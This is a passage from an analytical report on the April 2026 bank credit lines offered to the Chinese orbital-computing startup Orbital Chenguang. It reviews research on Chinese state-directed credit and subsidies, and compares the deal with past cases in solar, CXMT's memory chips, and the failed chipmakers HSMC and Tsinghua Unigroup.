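These commercial reasons depend partly on policy. Without official pressure to lend to technology firms, far fewer banks would have seen much value in such a young company. Anup Gholap, a space industry analyst quoted by The Wire China, calls the Chinese system "policy-guided competition". The April offers fit that description well, since the state made space and AI attractive to every bank at once and the banks then competed for the same small group of companies.

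Overall, the evidence favors the second explanation, with policy as the background and perhaps some informal encouragement from the city of Beijing. The size of the credit also fits. A bank that expected to pay out the money within a year or two would have had to choose an amount the company could repay. If it expected to review every loan later, it could write 5 billion yuan into a framework agreement almost as easily as 500 million, and the larger number would make a better announcement for both sides.

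## What studies find about state-directed credit

Chinese state support for industry is very large, and it has increased companies' size more reliably than their productivity. State-owned firms got more than their share of new bank loans in the stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis, the episode economists have studied most closely. These studies cover loans and subsidies that companies received, so the findings apply to Orbital Chenguang only if it uses its credit lines.

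### How much support there is, and how much is cheap credit

*Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates that the state gives its favored industries cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land worth about 4 percent of GDP a year. That would be roughly 5.6 trillion yuan a year for an economy the size of China's in 2025. The estimate is based on listed companies' accounts and the land registry.

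A June 2026 report by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, covers the largest firms in 15 industries worldwide. It puts their subsidies at $108 billion in 2024, or 1.3 percent of their sales. Between 2005 and 2024, firms based in China received three to eight times as much in subsidies, relative to sales, as firms based in OECD countries.

The OECD does not count a whole loan as a subsidy. It counts only the discount:

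Subsidy per year = amount borrowed × (market interest rate − rate the company pays)

If a company pays 3 percent on a loan of 100 million yuan when the market rate is 5 percent, the subsidy is 2 million yuan a year. At the same discount, Orbital Chenguang would receive a subsidy of about 1.15 billion yuan ($170 million) a year if it borrowed the full 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion), and none if it borrowed nothing. The annual subsidy, rather than the total credit, is the figure comparable to the OECD's $108 billion.

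*The market implications of industrial subsidies* (OECD, 2025) finds that cheap loans are by far the largest of the three kinds of subsidy it measures in China, ahead of grants and tax breaks. State banks make most of the country's corporate loans, often at rates close to the one-year benchmark. But cheap loans matter much less in technology industries, where companies depend more on selling shares. Orbital Chenguang, which has sold shares but has no known bank loan, fits that pattern so far.

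The estimates of cheap credit depend on a market rate that nobody can observe because state-owned banks dominate lending in China. Cheap credit to the space industry is especially hard to estimate. Several large state-owned aerospace groups stopped publishing their accounts online in the early 2020s, so the OECD has no 2024 estimate for Chinese aerospace firms.

### Which firms got the loans after 2008

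China responded to the financial crisis with 4 trillion yuan of public spending and looser lending rules, and new bank loans doubled. *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus* (Cong, Gao and colleagues, 2019) examines who received the extra credit. It matches loan records from the 19 largest Chinese banks, which accounted for 80 percent of bank lending to companies, with an annual survey of manufacturers.

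A firm may borrow more because its bank is lending more freely or because its own business is growing. To separate these causes, Cong and colleagues compared firms whose existing banks had increased lending at different rates. Suppose one factory's bank increased its lending by 40 percent and a similar factory's bank by 10 percent. If the first factory's borrowing then grew faster, the bank is the likely reason. The researchers counted only each bank's lending in other cities and industries, so that a local boom would not distort the comparison.

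An increase in the supply of credit had a 38 percent larger effect on borrowing by state-owned firms than by private ones, so an increase that raised a private firm's borrowing by 10 percent would raise a state-owned firm's by 13.8 percent. During the stimulus, extra credit went more to firms that produced less with their capital, a reversal of the earlier pattern. Cong and colleagues attribute about 70 percent of the resulting misallocation to credit moving from private to state-owned firms, and the rest to credit moving towards less productive private firms.

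The credit still affected firms' employment. Firms whose credit grew by an extra 1 percent increased their workforce by about 0.3 percent more than other firms did.

State-owned banks had closer ties to state-owned firms, but banks with more state ownership did not expand their lending faster during the stimulus. The state links of most of Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks are therefore a poor guide to how much they will lend. Cong and colleagues think the borrower's ties to the state mattered more than the bank's, because banks expected the government to rescue state-connected firms in trouble. They could not test this directly, but state-owned firms' loans had gone bad more often than other firms' loans before the stimulus, and the gap closed during it.

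In one study, 95 percent of new loans came from banks that already had a credit relationship with the borrower. Orbital Chenguang has no known record of bank borrowing, which puts it at a disadvantage. Its agreements with the banks could start such relationships, although an unused credit line gives a bank no evidence of how the company repays its debts.

Ho, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Distortion in Credit Allocation*, studied interest rates at one large state-owned bank over the same period. After the government announced the stimulus, the bank cut rates for state-owned firms by 0.36 standard deviations more than for comparable private ones. State-owned firms defaulted more often and their credit ratings had not improved, but the bank gave those ratings less weight than before when setting their rates.

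Ho and colleagues link most of this distortion to policies that favored certain industries. They found no similar gap in bankers' acceptances (bills that a bank promises to pay), which regulators watched less closely. If state-owned firms had simply been better customers, they should have received better terms there too. The evidence comes from one bank, and others may have behaved differently.

*Monetary Stimulus Amidst the Infrastructure Investment Spree* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2020) used loan data from every sector, which Cong and colleagues did not have. It found that infrastructure spending weakened the effect of looser monetary policy on loans to private firms and strengthened it for state-owned firms. Both studies concern an emergency, whereas in 2026 banks had plenty of money and were competing for technology clients. A private startup may therefore face less of a disadvantage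 than it would have in 2009.

Banks might also treat Orbital Chenguang as a state-connected firm because of its ties to the city of Beijing. If so, the research suggests they might lend to it more readily and at lower interest rates than its finances justified. A loan would then be weaker evidence that the bank believed in the business.

### Growth without higher productivity

The OECD's 2025 study tested what subsidies did for 482 of the world's largest manufacturers between 2005 and 2022. About a third of them were Chinese. Governments may choose firms that are already winning, or rescue firms that are failing, so a simple comparison of subsidized and unsubsidized firms would be misleading. The OECD used two statistical methods to correct for this:

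- An instrumental-variable method uses only the changes in subsidies that another factor can predict and that should be unrelated to the firm's own performance.
- A weighting method adjusts the sample so that firms with large and small subsidies are otherwise more alike.

With either method, an extra subsidy worth 1 percent of sales raised a firm's share of the world market by between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points. That is substantial, since the typical firm's share moved by only about 0.12 points a year. But subsidies had no significant effect on profitability or on investment relative to a firm's existing equipment, and their effect on productivity growth was either zero or negative.

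Tax breaks tended to increase profitability, while cheap loans reduced it. Cheap loans did less harm in China, probably because Chinese banks offer them routinely, while other governments often use them to rescue firms in trouble. When the OECD tested each kind of subsidy separately, most of the effects on market share were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study cannot show how much of Chinese firms' growth came from cheap credit.

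It also mostly measured effects within the same year, which could miss the benefits of research that takes a decade to produce results. The database leaves out shares that governments buy on generous terms, an important form of support for Chinese technology firms.

In its 2026 report, the OECD used these results to estimate that subsidies explain 59 percent of Chinese firms' gains in market share. It multiplied the average effect of a subsidy by the extra support Chinese firms received, then divided the result by their actual gains. China's commerce ministry rejected the report, according to the South China Morning Post. The ministry said that there is no agreed definition of subsidies, and that the OECD attributed the gains to subsidies alone and ignored Chinese firms' scale, efficiency and technology. The claim that the OECD considered only subsidies is overstated, since its estimate leaves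 41 percent of the gains to other causes. The objection about definitions is stronger, because the subsidy the OECD calculates for a cheap loan depends on the market interest rate it uses for comparison.

The IMF paper agrees with the OECD's results on productivity. Garcia-Macia and colleagues used a model of the economy to estimate that industrial policy lowers China's productivity by about 1.2 percent, because it moves workers and capital away from where they would produce most. Earlier research is more mixed. The OECD's review cites a 2015 study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, which found that support for competitive industries raised Chinese firms' productivity growth between 1998 and 2007. More recent work on grants to listed Chinese companies found no such gain.

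### What solar subsidies achieved

The best evidence that Chinese state support can produce innovation comes from solar power. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 1,718 solar firms in 358 cities and the text of every local solar policy the researchers could find. By 2020, 43 cities had introduced subsidies for making solar panels, installing them or developing new technology. The study compares each of these cities with a weighted combination of cities that never had a subsidy but had followed a similar path before the subsidy began.

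Solar patents rose by 64 percent in the subsidized cities, or about 8.4 a year for an average city. Production, exports and the number of firms also grew. Those gains might only reflect business moving from one city to another, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues modeled the whole country. They estimated that the subsidies caused 38 percent of the growth in the industry's revenue and half of the fall in solar prices. Each dollar of subsidy produced $1.65 of benefits for people in China, not counting climate benefits.

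These results can be reconciled with the OECD's. A subsidy can benefit the country through cheaper electricity while the manufacturers compete away their profits. But a bank is repaid from the borrower's income, not from what the borrower's customers save. Cheap computing from orbit could likewise benefit Chinese AI companies without enabling Orbital Chenguang to repay its loans.

The solar study cannot isolate the effect of bank credit because it groups cheap loans with tax breaks, cheap land and other subsidies. It also concludes that innovation subsidies are the best value, but that finding depends on the model because no city offered them without production subsidies.

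Other cities may find such a success hard to copy. A 2025 study by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, summarized in Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, found that firms had lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that imitated other cities' industrial policies. Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai are all promoting computing in space.

### The solar credit lines of 2010

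Credit lines to Chinese solar companies are also a close precedent for the April 2026 announcement. In 2010 and 2011, China Development Bank offered $47 billion in credit lines to at least 15 solar and wind companies. Five of the largest recipients had borrowed only $866 million of their combined $29 billion, about 3 percent, according to a 2011 Bloomberg story carried by IOL. American manufacturers nonetheless complained that their Chinese rivals relied on cheap state loans.

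| Company | Credit line | Borrowed by the end of 2010 | Share borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suntech | $7.8 billion | $343 million | 4.4% |
| Goldwind | $6 billion | 2.9 billion yuan (about $440 million) | About 7% |
| Yingli | $5.6 billion | $70,000 | Almost none |
| Trina Solar | $4.7 billion | $66.5 million | 1.4% |
| JA Solar | $4.7 billion | None | 0% |

The companies' explanations closely match how Chinese credit agreements work. Suntech described its deal as a framework similar to a letter of intent. Yingli said it had to negotiate each drawdown separately on normal market terms. Jessica Ng, an analyst at Bloomberg New Energy Finance, suggested that some companies may have found it cheaper to sell bonds or shares. Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China, both on Orbital Chenguang's list, had also offered credit to solar companies.

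If Orbital Chenguang also drew 3 percent of its credit, it would borrow about 1.7 billion yuan, although the solar figures cover only the first months of the credit lines. The solar companies also had factories, customers and large sales when they signed, which should have made it easier for them to borrow than it would be for Orbital Chenguang.

Another company in the program, LDK Solar, announced a credit deal about the same size as Orbital Chenguang's. China Development Bank would provide up to 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) over five years, according to PV Tech's *CDB to provide LDK Solar with $8.9bn for company growth initiatives*. Each loan had to meet the bank's risk rules. LDK's chairman said the deal showed the bank's confidence in the company.

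Quartz's *China Development Bank bets on Yingli as a solar survivor* reported that by 2013, LDK had partly defaulted on $24 million of bonds and had a $295 million payment to the bank due in June. LDK defaulted even though the unused part of its 60 billion yuan credit line was far larger than the payment it missed. Banks had also forced Suntech's Chinese business into bankruptcy after it defaulted on $541 million of bonds.

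The solar industry kept growing, and overcapacity returned. The OECD reports that subsidies helped build far more solar factories than the market needed, which led to falling prices, large losses and job cuts in 2024. The data used by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues end in 2020, so their estimate of the benefits excludes these losses.

### Memory chips in Hefei

The city of Hefei is China's best-known example of patient state investment. Its memory chip company, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), started in 2016 and launched its first major product in 2019. CXMT listed its shares on 27 July 2026 and ended the day worth more than 3.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *IPO, innovation and industry* (2026). The state magazine Beijing Review titled its account of the listing *Patient Capital Pays Off* (Zhang, 2026).

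Cao (2026), in *How China’s ‘Hefei model’ spawned a chipmaker’s multibillion-dollar IPO plan*, reported that Hefei had used more than 220 billion yuan of state capital to encourage investment in new industries. In an earlier deal with the display maker BOE, Hefei and stock market investors provided 9 billion yuan in share capital for a factory, and the city then arranged 8.5 billion in bank loans, according to KrASIA's *Hefei’s risky investment strategy paid off handsomely*. At the same ratio of share capital to loans, Orbital Chenguang would need about 61 billion yuan from investors to use all its bank credit, roughly 130 times what it appears to have raised.

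None of these studies measures how much of CXMT's success came from state money. The company probably could not have built its factories without that money, since memory chips require huge investment before the first sale. But CXMT also spent 20.6 billion yuan on research between 2023 and 2025, more than a fifth of its revenue, and benefited from a worldwide memory shortage as AI companies bought more chips. Without the AI boom, the same investment might have produced a competent manufacturer worth much less.

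CXMT was also entering an established market, where foreign companies were already making memory chips at a profit. Early Chinese solar companies likewise had customers abroad. Orbital Chenguang has to develop its technology and find out whether enough customers will pay for it, so the Hefei example probably makes its prospects look better than they are.

### Chip companies that failed

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) had strong local government backing and a former vice-president of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as its chief executive. It planned to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for advanced chips, but 112.3 billion yuan of the money never arrived, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). Construction stopped amid debts to suppliers and a court dispute over the land. By early 2021 the company had not produced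 a chip and was dismissing its staff.

The lack of money was a direct cause of HSMC's failure, but it was also a symptom of other problems. HSMC had not completed the land purchases and environmental reports for its second phase, which kept it from getting national funds. Two little-known individuals originally controlled the company, and it relied on an obscure research company for technology. TechNode (2020) reported that HSMC borrowed 582 million yuan against a lithography machine it had never used, which lenders could value even if they doubted the project. HSMC's prestigious backers and enormous budget had not persuaded enough investors and lenders to fund the rest of the project.

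Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company affiliated with Tsinghua University, failed after borrowing too much. In March 2017 it signed agreements for up to 150 billion yuan, with 100 billion in credit from China Development Bank and the rest from a state chip fund. Caixin's *Unigroup Gets 150 Billion Yuan in New Credit* (2017) reported, citing a Unigroup insider, that each specific agreement would need separate discussions. The company had been buying other chip businesses, largely with debt, and later defaulted on billions of dollars of bonds.

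In July 2021 a Beijing court accepted a request from Huishang Bank, one of Unigroup's creditors, to restructure the company, according to Caixin (2021). Pan, writing in the South China Morning Post, put Unigroup's total liabilities at about $30.8 billion. Debt contributed much more directly to this collapse than to HSMC's. But neither report gives the amount of China Development Bank credit that Unigroup used, so its failure cannot be traced to that agreement. Huishang is state-owned, and its petition shows that a state-owned bank will sometimes take a prominent technology company to court over unpaid debts.

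### Applying the research to one startup

These are the famous cases, and studies of large manufacturers leave out startups that failed early. Even if the data included Orbital Chenguang, an average effect would be a poor predictor of its results, because a single startup can fail completely or grow a hundredfold. The research is more useful for judging what kind of state money would help the company.

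A below-market interest rate would make little difference at this stage. If the company borrowed 700 million yuan for the first phase of its plan at 2 percentage points below the market rate, it would save 14 million yuan a year, less than 2 percent of the upper estimate of the phase's cost. Getting a loan at all would help more, since a lender with no policy reasons to support the company might refuse to lend at any interest rate.

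Time is a more serious problem. CXMT needed three years to launch its first major product and ten to reach the stock market. Its shareholders could wait that long, but under China's lending rules, companies normally have to start repaying long-term loans well before then. If orbital data centers take as long to develop, the equivalent of Hefei's patient capital would be for Orbital Chenguang to sell much larger stakes to Beijing's city funds, then borrow from banks once customers were paying.
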